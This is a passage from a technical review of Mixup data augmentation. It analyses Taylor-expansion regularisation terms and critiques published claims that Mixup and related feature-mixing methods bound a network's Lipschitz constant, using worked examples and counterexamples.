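At the minimum of $R$ the mean residual is zero, because the intercept $b$ can remove any nonzero mean, so the same $w$ and $b$ minimise both terms of $R_{\text{mix}}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives $c=1/6$ and $R_{\text{mix}}=\frac23R+\frac13\bar r^2$. Stronger mixing raises $c$ towards $1/4$ but does not move the minimum, so the fitted slope is always exactly the ordinary least squares slope.

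Mixup can strengthen a penalty from another source. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the blends adds the ridge term $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, and Mixup multiplies the error term by $1-2c$. The solution is therefore the same as without Mixup but with noise of variance $\sigma^2/(1-2c)$. This makes the ridge penalty effectively 1.5 times as strong at $\alpha=1$, and the factor approaches 2 as $\alpha$ grows.

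Baena and colleagues claim that Local Mixup also leaves linear fits unchanged, but the cancellation requires all pairs to have equal weight. Local Mixup favours nearby pairs, which generally changes the fitted line.

The equivalence also fails when the function is curved in its input. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* fits the parabola $b+wx^2$ to the earlier three-point example, where the points $-1$, 0 and 1 have labels 1, 0 and 1. Standard training fits the labels exactly with $b=0$ and $w=1$. With uniform mixing weights, minimising the Mixup loss gives $b=17/48\approx0.35$ and $w=45/64\approx0.70$. The steepest slope between the points drops from 2 to 1.4, and the output at the middle point rises from 0 to 0.35. Mixup does reduce the slope in this small model, but the model no longer fits the labels exactly.

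## The penalty on slopes that Mixup adds to the training loss

A trained network is less flexible than the exact Mixup-optimal classifier and more flexible than a linear model, so the results for those two cases don't determine how steep it will be. The usual way to study networks is to rewrite the Mixup loss as the standard loss plus extra terms that involve the network's slopes. Two groups independently derived such formulas in 2020. The formulas include a penalty on slopes, but it is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound, and in a small example with a known exact solution, it isn't what limits the slope.

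### Expanding the loss around each training example

The derivation by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help Robustness and Generalization?*, starts from the fact that cross-entropy is linear in the label. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, let $f(x)$ be the score and $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ the probability of class 1. The loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)=\log(1+e^{f(x)})-y\,f(x).$$

The loss of a blend $\tilde x$ against a mixed label is therefore a mixture of two losses with unmixed labels:

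$$\ell(f(\tilde x),\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j)=\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y_j).$$

Exchanging the two examples, and $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$, turns the second term into the first. Averaged over all pairs, the two terms are equal, so the Mixup loss is the average of $2\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y_i)$. Multiplying the density of Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ by $2\lambda$ gives the density of Beta$(\alpha+1,\alpha)$, and hence

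$$L_{\text{mix}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E_{\lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)}\,\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j),\,y_i\big).$$

Mixing both inputs and labels gives exactly the same average loss as mixing only the inputs, keeping the first example's label, and giving that example a larger share of the mixed input. At $\alpha=1$, that share averages 2/3.

Now let $s=1-\lambda$ be the share of the other example and $\Delta=x_j-x_i$, so that the blend is $x_i+s\Delta$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $p-y$, and the second derivative is $p(1-p)$. By the chain rule, the loss at the blend is approximately

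$$\ell_i+s\,(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\Delta+\frac{s^2}{2}\Big[p_i(1-p_i)\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\Delta\big)^2+(p_i-y_i)\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2f(x_i)\,\Delta\Big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the unmixed example. Averaging over $s$ and over both examples gives

$$L_{\text{mix}}=L_{\text{std}}+R_1+R_2+R_3+\text{remainder},$$

$$R_1=\frac{\mathbb E[s]}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar x-x_i),$$

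$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb E[s^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top S_i\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

$$R_3=\frac{\mathbb E[s^2]}{2n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,\frac1n\sum_j(x_j-x_i)^\top\nabla^2f(x_i)(x_j-x_i).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean input, and $S_i$ is the average of $(x_j-x_i)(x_j-x_i)^\top$ over all $j$, which equals the covariance matrix of the inputs plus $(\bar x-x_i)(\bar x-x_i)^\top$. The coefficients are $\mathbb E[s]=\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$ and $\mathbb E[s^2]=\alpha/(2(2\alpha+1))$, which are 1/3 and 1/6 at $\alpha=1$.

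$R_1$ depends on the slope from each example towards the mean of the data. An example adds to $R_1$ if moving it towards the mean lowers the score of its correct class, and it adds more if the fall is steeper. $R_2$ penalises squared slopes, with more weight on directions in which the data vary more. $R_3$ depends on curvature and is zero for ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear and so have zero second derivatives almost everywhere.

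ReLU networks without bias terms also satisfy $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ almost everywhere. If the inputs have mean zero, $R_1$ becomes $\mathbb E[s]$ times the average of $(y_i-p_i)f(x_i)$. This expression contains no gradient, so for these networks only $R_2$ acts on slopes directly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues use this quadratic approximation to derive both their robustness theorem and their bound on test error.

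### Logistic regression on two points

The expansion is easy to test where the exact answer is known. Take the points $-1$ and $1$ with labels 0 and 1, the score $f(x)=wx$, and $\alpha=1$. Both points give their correct class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the terms are

$$L_{\text{std}}=\log(1+e^{-w}),\qquad R_1=\frac{w(1-p)}{3},\qquad R_2=\frac{w^2p(1-p)}{6},\qquad R_3=0.$$

| Slope $w$ | $p$ | $L_{\text{std}}$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum | Exact Mixup loss |
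|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.276 | 0.320 |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.274 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.351 |

The exact loss is lowest near $w=3.5$. The approximation is good at $w=1$ but has no minimum at all. Its derivative is

$$-\frac23(1-p)-\frac{w^2p(1-p)(2p-1)}{6},$$

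which is negative for every positive $w$, so the approximate loss falls towards zero as the slope grows without limit. $R_1$ is largest at about $w=1.3$ and $R_2$ at about $w=2.4$. Beyond those values a steeper slope makes the model so confident at the two training points that both penalties shrink. The exact loss stays high because a steep model is also confident about blends near the middle, where the targets are close to one half. The derivatives at the two ends contain almost no information about those blends.

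The expansion assumes that $s$ is small, but at $\alpha=1$ a quarter of the draws have $s$ above one half. A smaller $\alpha$ makes large steps less frequent but doesn't shorten them. Even as $\alpha$ approaches zero, three quarters of $\mathbb E[s^2]$ comes from blends in which the other example has more than half the weight. The coefficient of the slope penalty therefore comes mostly from the blends for which the local approximation is least reliable.

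### Terms that offset each other

It is tempting to read $R_2$ as "the" effect of Mixup because it resembles ridge regression. Squared error shows why that is risky. For a linear function with centred inputs and labels, the expansion is exact, and $R_2$ does penalise the slope. But $R_1$ rewards it, and the two add up to

$$R_1+R_2=-\mathbb E[s]\,L_{\text{std}}+\text{constant}.$$

This is the earlier identity for squared error in another form: Mixup only rescales the loss and leaves the least squares slope unchanged.

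Zhang, Deng and colleagues also offer a simpler formula for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They divide each blend by $\lambda$, on the grounds that rescaling the data doesn't affect the predictions of such a model. With centred data, this leaves a single ridge-like penalty, proportional to

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda^2}\right]w^\top\Sigma w,$$

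where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The argument would work for one common factor. But $\lambda$ differs from blend to blend, and a single weight vector can't compensate for many different factors. With squared error and $\alpha=2$, the formula would shrink the slope to a quarter of the least squares value, although Mixup leaves it unchanged. For $\alpha\le1$, the range that people mostly use, the expectation is infinite.

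### Shrunken data with correlated noise

The other decomposition expands around a better-chosen point. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, name the two examples in each pair so that the first always has the larger share. Its weight $\theta$ then lies between 1/2 and 1, and has mean $\bar\theta$. If we fix the first example and average over partners and weights, the blend and its label are

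$$\tilde x_i=\bar x+\bar\theta(x_i-\bar x),\qquad \tilde y_i=\bar y+\bar\theta(y_i-\bar y).$$

Every example has moved towards the mean of the data, and its label towards the average label. At $\alpha=1$, $\bar\theta=3/4$, so with ten equally common classes, the label of a cat example falls from 1 to 0.775 for "cat" and rises from 0 to 0.025 for each other class.

Individual blends scatter around this average. Carratino and colleagues write them as $(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\tilde y_i+\varepsilon_i)$, where the noise terms $\delta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ have mean zero, and show that the Mixup loss is exactly the standard loss on these noisy, shrunken examples. The noise terms are correlated because they come from the same partner and the same weight, so noise that moves a cat picture towards a dog also moves its label towards "dog".

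They then expand to second order in the noise. The first-order terms vanish because the noise averages to zero, and four terms remain. We call them $T_1$ to $T_4$ to keep them apart from $R_1$ to $R_3$. $T_4$ involves the second derivative of the loss with respect to the label, which is zero for cross-entropy. $T_2$ is a curvature term like $R_3$. For two classes the other two are

$$T_1=\frac1{2n}\sum_i v_i\,(\nabla f(\tilde x_i)-J_i)^\top C_i\,(\nabla f(\tilde x_i)-J_i),\qquad T_3=-\frac1{2n}\sum_i\frac{c_i^\top C_i^{-1}c_i}{v_i}.$$

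Here $v_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ at the shrunken example, $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the input noise, and $c_i$ is the covariance between the input noise and the label noise. The vector $J_i$ equals $C_i^{-1}c_i/v_i$.

The abstract of *On Mixup Regularization* lists "reduction of the Lipschitz constant of the estimator" among Mixup's effects, a claim based on the term $T_1$. The derivation requires small noise and a function with continuous second derivatives, and the formula requires an invertible $C_i$.

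Even under those assumptions, $T_1$ pulls the slope towards that of a linear model, not towards zero. For a given level of confidence, it is smallest when $\nabla f=J_i$. The slope of the probability, $v_i\nabla f$, then equals $C_i^{-1}c_i$, which is the slope of an ordinary linear regression of the labels on the inputs with some extra weight on example $i$. Carratino and colleagues note in their discussion that the term favours networks that imitate a good linear model. It reduces the slope of a network steeper than this linear model and increases the slope of a flatter one.

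The target $J_i$ also rises with confidence. In the two-point example, the regression slope is 1/2, so the score's target slope is 2 when $p=0.5$, 4.6 when $p=0.875$ and about 50 when $p=0.99$. $T_3$ becomes more negative as confidence grows, which rewards a steeper score.

The same example shows what the shrinking and the noise each contribute. At $\alpha=1$, the shrunken points are $-0.75$ and $0.75$, with labels 0.125 and 0.875.

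| Training data | Best slope $w$ |
|---|---|
| Original points and labels | Grows without limit |
| Shrunken points and labels, no noise | 2.6 |
| Shrunken points and labels, with $T_1$ and $T_3$ | 4.0 |
| Exact Mixup loss | 3.5 |

Expanding around the shrunken points works much better than expanding around the original ones. The approximate loss has a minimum, and at $w=3.5$ it is 0.256, while the exact loss is 0.274. But the noise, whose effect the slope terms describe, raises the best slope from 2.6 to 3.5. The slope stays finite because the labels have shrunk, so unlimited confidence no longer lowers the loss. As with the linear classifiers in the previous section, this limits the scale of the score and leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

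### How well the approximations have held up

Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on the two-moons data, once with the true Mixup loss and once with the quadratic approximation. The loss curves nearly coincided. But they computed each curve with the loss used in that training run, so the agreement doesn't show that the two versions of each model had the same slopes or boundary. The two-moons inputs also have only two dimensions.

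Carratino and colleagues also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with their approximate loss. Its training loss, test loss, accuracy and distribution of confidence on test images resembled those of a LeNet trained with real Mixup. They had to leave out the curvature term $T_2$ because it made training numerically unstable, so these results support the expansion without $T_2$ and not the full expansion.

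They also evaluated the penalty terms on trained networks. The terms were smaller for networks trained with Mixup than for those trained on the original or the shrunken data, but the Mixup networks didn't have the lowest loss on the shrunken data. This is consistent with Mixup trading some fit for a lower penalty. But the penalty is small when the network's slopes match those of the linear model, so a small penalty doesn't establish that the slopes are small. I expect LeNet is also a favourable case, since it is far less accurate than the networks people usually train with Mixup.

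### Derivatives of every order

One response to the large steps is to keep more terms of the expansion. In *MixupE*, Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) extend it to any order $K$ for networks with enough derivatives. They conclude that Mixup implicitly regularises directional derivatives of all orders along the lines from each training example to the others. Their remainder still vanishes only as $s$ approaches zero.

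Adding orders doesn't always help. In the two-point example, the Taylor series for a blend of the two points converges only if

$$s<\frac{\sqrt{w^2+\pi^2}}{2w},$$

which is 0.67 at $w=3.5$. About a tenth of the draws exceed this value, and for them the series diverges. The theorem remains true, since the remainder absorbs the discrepancy, but a long list of derivatives at the training points needn't describe the Mixup loss.

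The more useful observation in *MixupE* concerns the sign of the first-order term. Zou and colleagues write it as a sum over classes, in which the size of each class's gradient has the coefficient

$$(p_k-y_k)\cos(\text{angle between }\nabla f_k(x_i)\text{ and }\bar x-x_i).$$

Minimising the term shrinks the gradient if the coefficient is positive and enlarges it if the coefficient is negative. Suppose the data have mean zero, and a model with slope 1 gives a probability of 0.27 to a point at $-1$ whose label is 1. The point contributes $(0.27-1)\times1\times1=-0.73$ to the sum in $R_1$, and a steeper slope in the same wrong direction makes this contribution more negative.

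They looked for such cases in two residual networks trained with Mixup on CIFAR-10 and found negative coefficients early in training. Their plot shows only the lowest coefficient over all images and classes, so it proves that the sign can be wrong, but not that this happens often or that the whole term is negative.

The proposed remedy, MixupE, adds the absolute value of the first-order term to the Mixup loss. Computing gradients at every step would be slow, so MixupE replaces the term with $(y-p)\cdot f(x)$, using the same property of ReLU networks that removed the gradient from $R_1$. The replacement requires one extra pass of the unmixed images through the network, and it assumes that the inputs have mean zero and the network has no biases.

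The absolute value makes the penalty positive, but it doesn't guarantee a gentler slope. For the two points, the added term is $w(1-p)/3$, which decreases once $w$ exceeds 1.3. Adding it with weight 1 raises the best slope from 3.5 to about 4.3. At $w=3.5$, $R_2$ is also larger than $R_1$, contrary to the assumption in the argument for MixupE that the first-order term dominates. This example gives no reason to expect MixupE to reduce the Lipschitz constant, whatever its effect on accuracy.

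### Other ways of mixing images

The same derivation applies to CutMix and to any other method that combines two images with a mask. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, let a mask $M$ give each pixel its own mixing weight, with average $\lambda$. For inputs with mean zero, they obtain the same three terms. $R_1$ is identical for every mask. The masks differ in how $R_2$ and $R_3$ weight each pair of pixels $j$ and $k$, through the coefficient

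$$a_{jk}=\mathbb E\big[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\big].$$

In Mixup every pixel has the same weight, so $a_{jk}=(1-\lambda)^2$ for all pairs. In CutMix $a_{jk}$ is the probability that the pasted rectangle covers both pixels. This probability is $1-\lambda$ when $j=k$ and falls with distance, reaching 0 when the pixels are too far apart for the rectangle to cover both. With $\lambda=0.5$ and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the rectangle's sides are about 45 pixels long. The CutMix coefficient then falls from about 0.5 for neighbours to 0 for pixels farther apart than that, while the Mixup coefficient is 0.25 for every pair.

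The difference matters when slopes cancel. Suppose that two images differ by 1 at each of two distant pixels, and that the score has slope 5 at one pixel and $-5$ at the other. The score doesn't change along the Mixup segment, so the second-order slope penalty for this pair is zero. CutMix can replace one pixel without the other, and its penalty at $\lambda=0.5$ is proportional to $0.5\times25+0.5\times25=25$. CutMix therefore penalizes some slopes that Mixup doesn't. If the two pixels are neighbours, the rectangle nearly always covers both or neither, so the slopes cancel under CutMix too.

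Park and colleagues compared products of pixel gradients in networks trained on small ImageNet images. CutMix gave relatively small products for nearby pixels, as expected from the coefficients. They normalised the values, so the comparison covers the pattern of the slopes, not their overall size. They also varied how they cropped the training images. CutMix was 6.1 percentage points more accurate than Mixup when objects looked small, and Mixup was 0.7 points more accurate when objects looked large. They had predicted this from the idea that nearby pixels matter more for small objects. The accuracy results are indirect evidence, since accuracy can change for many other reasons.

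They also prove that, under a mild condition, there is a mask that produces any given set of coefficients, if mask values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. So one could in principle design a mask to penalise chosen slopes. Their two practical designs, HMix and GMix, keep mask values within that range and fall between Mixup and CutMix.

To check the expansion, they trained logistic regression on two-moons data and again found similar loss curves. The plotted losses lie roughly between 0.45 and 0.75, where the approximation was also accurate for the two points above. The assumption of small steps is harder to defend for CutMix than for Mixup, because CutMix replaces every pasted pixel completely, however small the rectangle.

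### Why the penalty is not a Lipschitz bound

Suppose we set aside the doubts about the approximation and assume that training keeps $R_2$ small. The Lipschitz constant could still be very large.

$R_2$ is an average over training examples, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere. If the score has slope 1 at 49,999 of CIFAR-10's training images and slope 100 at the remaining one, the average squared slope is only 1.2. The penalty also doesn't cover the space between examples. A function that is flat around every training point and jumps halfway between them has zero gradient and curvature at every training point, so $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are all zero. The exact Mixup loss does depend on the function's values along the segments between examples, but it can favour a jump there, as shown in the previous section.

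The penalty depends on a slope's direction as well as its location. If the data have standard deviation $\tau$ around $x_i$ in some direction, a slope $g$ in that direction contributes to $R_2$ in proportion to $\tau^2g^2$. A slope of 100 where $\tau=0.01$ therefore adds no more than a slope of 1 where $\tau=1$. If the data don't vary in a direction at all, a slope in that direction adds nothing. In the earlier example of $u+1000v$, the data don't vary along $v$, so only the slope of 1 along $u$ contributes to $R_2$.

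The penalty is weaker still where the network is confident, because it is weighted by $p(1-p)$, the same factor that flattened confident predictions in the analysis of ICT. For the same penalty, the score can be 5 times as steep at 99% confidence as at 50%, and 50 times as steep at 99.99%. Carratino and colleagues argue that the shrunken labels limit confidence and so keep the penalty active. They do limit it, but the exact Mixup optimum for the two points still has 97% confidence at the training points, where the weight is about 0.03.

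A small total doesn't imply a small $R_2$, because the other terms can be negative. $R_1$ is negative when enough examples lie on the wrong side, and the sign of $R_3$ depends on the curvature.

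## Arguments that link Mixup to a Lipschitz bound

Three published arguments connect Mixup directly to a Lipschitz constant, without using the Taylor expansion. None proves that training with Mixup limits a network's slope. But each is partly correct, and the correct parts of two of them combine to give a limited bound on slopes along the segments.

### A curvature inequality

Mai and colleagues start with a function $f$ whose gradient-Lipschitz constant is $\kappa$. They prove that its linearity gap satisfies

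$$\big|f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')-[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')]\big|\ \le\ \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)\kappa}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2.$$

The proof writes both parts of the gap as integrals of the slope. Going from $x'$ to the blend changes $f$ by

$$\lambda\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x'+\lambda t(x-x')\big)\cdot(x-x')\,dt.$$

A straight line between the two ends would change by $\lambda[f(x)-f(x')]$, which is the same integral with $t$ in place of $\lambda t$ inside the gradient. The linearity gap is the difference between the two integrals. For each $t$, the two gradients are taken at points $(1-\lambda)t\lVert x-x'\rVert$ apart, so they differ by at most $\kappa$ times that distance. Averaging over $t$, whose mean is 1/2, gives the inequality. The bound can't be improved in general, because $f(x)=x^2$, with $\kappa=2$, gives equality.

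The difficulty is in what Mai and colleagues infer from it. They treat the Mixup loss as a proxy for the left-hand side and argue that minimising it, with well-chosen mixing weights, helps to control $\kappa$. Solving the inequality for $\kappa$ gives

$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{2\times\text{gap}}{\lambda(1-\lambda)\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}.$$

A large gap therefore proves that $\kappa$ is large, but a small gap doesn't limit how large $\kappa$ can be. For example, with labels 0 and 1 at the points 0 and 1, the function $t+0.01\sin(1000t)$ stays within 0.01 of the mixed label everywhere on the segment, and its linearity gap is at most 0.02. Yet $\kappa$ is about 10,000, and the slope reaches 11. Mai and colleagues describe Mixup as a lower bound on the gradient-Lipschitz constant. That description is accurate for the linearity gap, suitably rescaled, but reducing the gap doesn't necessarily reduce the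 constant.

The inequality is a weak constraint for distant pairs, because a probability can't have a linearity gap above 1. With $\lambda=1/2$ and two images a distance of 10 apart, the right-hand side is $12.5\,\kappa$, so every function with $\kappa\ge0.08$ satisfies the inequality automatically. Mai and colleagues conclude that the choice of $\lambda$ matters most for distant pairs. The allowed gap does depend more strongly on $\lambda$ for these pairs, but a measured gap gives less information about $\kappa$.

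The Mixup loss is also an imperfect proxy for the gap, because a constant function has $\kappa=0$ and no gap but a high Mixup loss. Keeping $\kappa$ small therefore doesn't require a small Mixup loss, contrary to what Mai and colleagues say. Their starting assumption also fails for any ReLU network with kinks, because the network is piecewise linear and its gradient jumps at each kink, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant.

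A year later, Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang (2020), in *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization*, published a similar proposition with a different proof. They assume that $f$ is convex, which a neural network generally isn't, and show that $\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2-f(x)$ is then convex as well. Applying the definition of convexity to this second function gives

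$$\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')-f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')\ \le\ \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)\kappa}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2.$$

Mai and colleagues print the conclusion with the sign of the left-hand side reversed. For a convex function, that version is trivial because the output at a blend never exceeds the blend of the outputs, so the left-hand side is never positive. Their proof covers both signs and doesn't need convexity, so the proposition still holds.

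Gyawali and colleagues then argue that minimising the Mixup loss must control $\kappa$, because for a given pair of inputs only $\kappa$ can change on the right-hand side during training. But the left-hand side can fall while $\kappa$ stays the same or rises.

They are clear that $\kappa$ isn't the slope. They write that Mixup encourages linear behaviour but doesn't limit how steep the line is, and they add a separate penalty to limit it. Near each training input they search for the small change $r$ that maximises

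$$\frac{\text{distance between } f(x)\text{ and }f(x+r)}{\text{distance between } x\text{ and }x+r},$$

and they add this ratio to the loss. Added to MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, the penalty lowered the error rate from 12.9% to 9.5%. On SVHN with 250 labels the change was from 3.65% to 3.58%, well within the variation between runs. These results suggest that controlling slopes can add something to Mixup, but they don't show how steep either network was. Gyawali and colleagues left the estimation of Lipschitz constants to future work.

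Later papers have sometimes repeated the result without the distinction. *Mixup Domain Adaptations for Dynamic Remaining Useful Life Predictions* (2024), on predicting how long machines will keep working, restates the proposition but omits "of the gradient" when it concludes that the mixing weight matters for controlling "the Lipschitz constant". *G-Mix* (2023), which combines Mixup with a search for flat minima of the training loss, has a theorem with "Lipschitz continuity" in its name. That theorem concerns how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the network's weights or with the data, and it doesn't bound how fast the classifier's output changes with its input.

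### Steep directions that leave the loss unchanged

A simple construction separates the Mixup loss from the slope completely. Suppose that a vector $u$ of length 1 is orthogonal to every training input, and add $A\,u\cdot x$ to one class's score. Every blend is also orthogonal to $u$:

$$u\cdot(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')=\lambda\,u\cdot x+(1-\lambda)\,u\cdot x'=0.$$

The Mixup loss is therefore the same for every $A$. So is $\kappa$, because adding a linear function doesn't change how fast the gradient varies. But the slope in the direction $u$ grows with $A$. If $A=1000$ and another class's score is 5 higher than this one's, a step of about 0.005 along $u$ is enough to reverse their order, assuming the rest of the network changes little over that step.

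Such directions occur in real data. The corner pixels in MNIST are black in every training image, so with black coded as 0, the weights on those pixels have no effect on the Mixup loss. Gradient descent leaves these weights at their initial values unless weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, shrinks them. If a trained network has a small slope in these directions, that comes from its initialisation or weight decay, not from Mixup.

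When the training inputs span the whole input space, no such $u$ exists. In that case, if the score is linear without an intercept and both classes occur, the Mixup loss has a single minimiser with a finite slope, as in the two-point example. The slope can still be large in directions where the inputs barely vary.

A flexible network has much more freedom than a linear score. In two or more dimensions, a finite number of segments can't fill the input space, so some small ball touches none of them. Adding $A$ times a smooth bump inside that ball to the network's function doesn't change the Mixup loss, but the Lipschitz constant and $\kappa$ both grow without limit as $A$ increases. The construction works for any finite training set, including one that spans the space. An argument for a Lipschitz bound would therefore need a further premise about which functions the network can represent or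 which ones gradient descent tends to find, and neither proof supplies one.

### The slope that an exact fit requires

Baena and colleagues start from the floor that the training labels set on the Lipschitz constant. With any two different labels counted as 1 apart, it is

$$Q=\frac{1}{\text{smallest distance between two inputs with different labels}}.$$

They then enlarge each class by adding every segment of length at most $\varepsilon$ between two of its examples. Raising $\varepsilon$ only adds points to the classes, so the smallest distance between classes cannot increase and $Q$ cannot decrease. On CIFAR-10, their $Q$ rises from 0.073 to 0.11, which means that the smallest distance falls from about 13.7 to about 9.1.

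$Q$ is infinite if segments from two classes cross, as in the cross of four points.

Baena and colleagues count only segments within a class, but blends of different classes add constraints of their own. Suppose that a cat with label 0 is at the origin and a dog with label 1 is at distance 1. A second dog is at distance 10, in a direction that differs by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The three labels alone require a slope of 1. One tenth of the way to the distant dog, the mixed label is 0.1, and this blend is only about 0.1 away from the nearby dog, whose label is 1. A function that fits both needs a slope of at least

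$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1}=9.$$

Halving the angle would roughly double the required slope. Discarding all segments longer than 5 brings it back to 1.

The geometric argument for keeping short segments is that blends of nearby examples are less likely to land among examples of another class and raise the minimum slope less. Baena and colleagues still don't recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ to minimise $Q$, because longer segments provide more training data and may help the network generalise.

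Their experiments support that caution. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.98% with standard training, 4.13% with Mixup and 4.03% with exponentially decaying weights on the pairs. Standard training has the lowest $Q$ and did worst. The exponential weights can't have helped by lowering $Q$, because they never reach zero, so an exact fit still has to match every segment. At the reported setting, a pair at distance $d$ has weight $e^{-0.003d}$, which is still 0.86 for two images 50 apart. They also chose this setting by its error on the test images, which makes the gain of 0.1 percentage points over Mixup hard to interpret.

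The bound applies to functions that fit their targets exactly, but trained networks fit them only approximately. If the output may miss each label by up to $e$, two differently labelled points need outputs only $1-2e$ apart. With $e=0.2$, the minimum Lipschitz constant for CIFAR-10 with all the within-class segments is $0.6\times0.11=0.066$, which is below the 0.073 that an exact fit of the original images requires. Mixup's blends can therefore make an exact fit steeper, but a network can avoid this by fitting less exactly, and the argument does not show that Mixup makes the network flatter.

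### Dynamic Feature Aggregation

Dynamic Feature Aggregation, a training method from 2022, comes with the strongest claim of the three. Its published proof concludes that minimising its loss ensures Lipschitz continuity with any chosen constant $K$. The method acts on the network's hidden features. If $F(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$ and $\tilde x$ is a blend of $x$ and $x'$, the aim is a small distance between

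$$\lambda F(x)+(1-\lambda)F(x')\quad\text{and}\quad F(\tilde x)+\text{noise}.$$

The noise is a small Gaussian term meant to reduce overfitting. As in ICT, the target is a mixture of the network's own outputs, so constant features would make the loss minimal apart from the noise. To keep the classes apart, the method replaces the last layer with a fixed orthogonal classifier, in which each class $k$ has a vector $w_k$ at right angles to all the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptiveMix*, who use the same feature loss, give the score as

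$$z_k=\frac{w_k\cdot F(x)}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert F(x)\rVert}.$$

This score depends only on the direction of the features, so dividing all the features by 100 leaves every score, decision and adversarial example unchanged. But it divides the Lipschitz constant of $F$ by 100 and, if we ignore the noise, shrinks the feature loss. So even a proven Lipschitz bound on $F$ wouldn't imply that the classifier as a whole is robust.

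The proof is meant to show that if $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, the distance in the loss is at most $K$ times the distance from $\tilde x$ to itself, which is zero. If this were correct, every Lipschitz function would be linear along every segment. The function $\lvert x\rvert$ is a counterexample because it is Lipschitz but has a kink at 0.

One error is an identity for distances. Write $v$ and $v'$ for the features of the two images and $\tilde v$ for the features of their blend. The proof sets $d(\tilde v,\ \lambda v+(1-\lambda)v')$ equal to

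$$\lambda d(\tilde v,v)+(1-\lambda)d(\tilde v,v')-d(\tilde v,0)-d(\lambda v,(1-\lambda)v')+d(\lambda v,0)+d((1-\lambda)v',0).$$

If $v=v'=0$, the left-hand side is $d(\tilde v,0)$ and the right-hand side is 0, so $\tilde v$ would have to be zero. The underlying hypothesis of a "linear metric" has the same defect. It relates the distances among four points, and setting $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ forces every distance to be zero, so no useful measure of distance satisfies it.

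The proof also applies the Lipschitz inequality to terms with minus signs. Suppose $K=1$, two input distances are both 3, and the corresponding feature distances are 3 and 1. Each feature distance is within its limit, but the input distances differ by 0 and the feature distances differ by 2, so the inequality fails for the differences.

Even without these errors, the proof would address the wrong implication. It is meant to derive zero loss from the assumption that the function is Lipschitz, but the conclusion requires zero loss to imply a Lipschitz bound with the chosen $K$. The function $1000x$ is a counterexample to this implication for $K=1$.

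Liu and colleagues published a revised proof, with AdaptiveMix as the name for the feature loss. They apply it mainly to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Some versions need a discriminator with a limited slope, so a Lipschitz guarantee would be valuable there. The revised theorem makes a weaker claim, that the method is an "approximate solution" under the L1 norm, which measures a vector by the sum of its absolute entries. The new proof bounds the feature loss by $K$ times

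$$B=\lVert\tilde x-\lambda x\rVert_1+\lVert\tilde x-(1-\lambda)x'\rVert_1$$

and estimates $B$ as zero, on the grounds that $\lambda$ averages 1/2 and the two images have the same expected value. But subtracting $\lambda x$ from the blend leaves $(1-\lambda)x'$, and the other difference leaves $\lambda x$, so

$$B=(1-\lambda)\lVert x'\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1.$$

This is an average of the sizes of the two images, and it is zero only if every image that contributes to it is all black. For CIFAR-sized images whose 3,072 values average 0.5, $B$ is 1,536. Centring the data doesn't help, because two random vectors can have the same mean and still be far apart in every draw.

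Another step of the revised proof assumes that

$$d(\tilde v,\lambda v)+d(\tilde v,(1-\lambda)v')\ \ge\ d(\tilde v,\lambda v+(1-\lambda)v').$$

With $\lambda=1/2$, $v=v'=2$ and $\tilde v=1$, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. The final step again infers a Lipschitz bound from a small loss. Liu and colleagues also argue intuitively that shrinking the features should keep feature distances below image distances. Shrinking lowers the Lipschitz constant of $F$, but with the orthogonal classifier it need not change any decision.

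### From small errors to a small linearity gap

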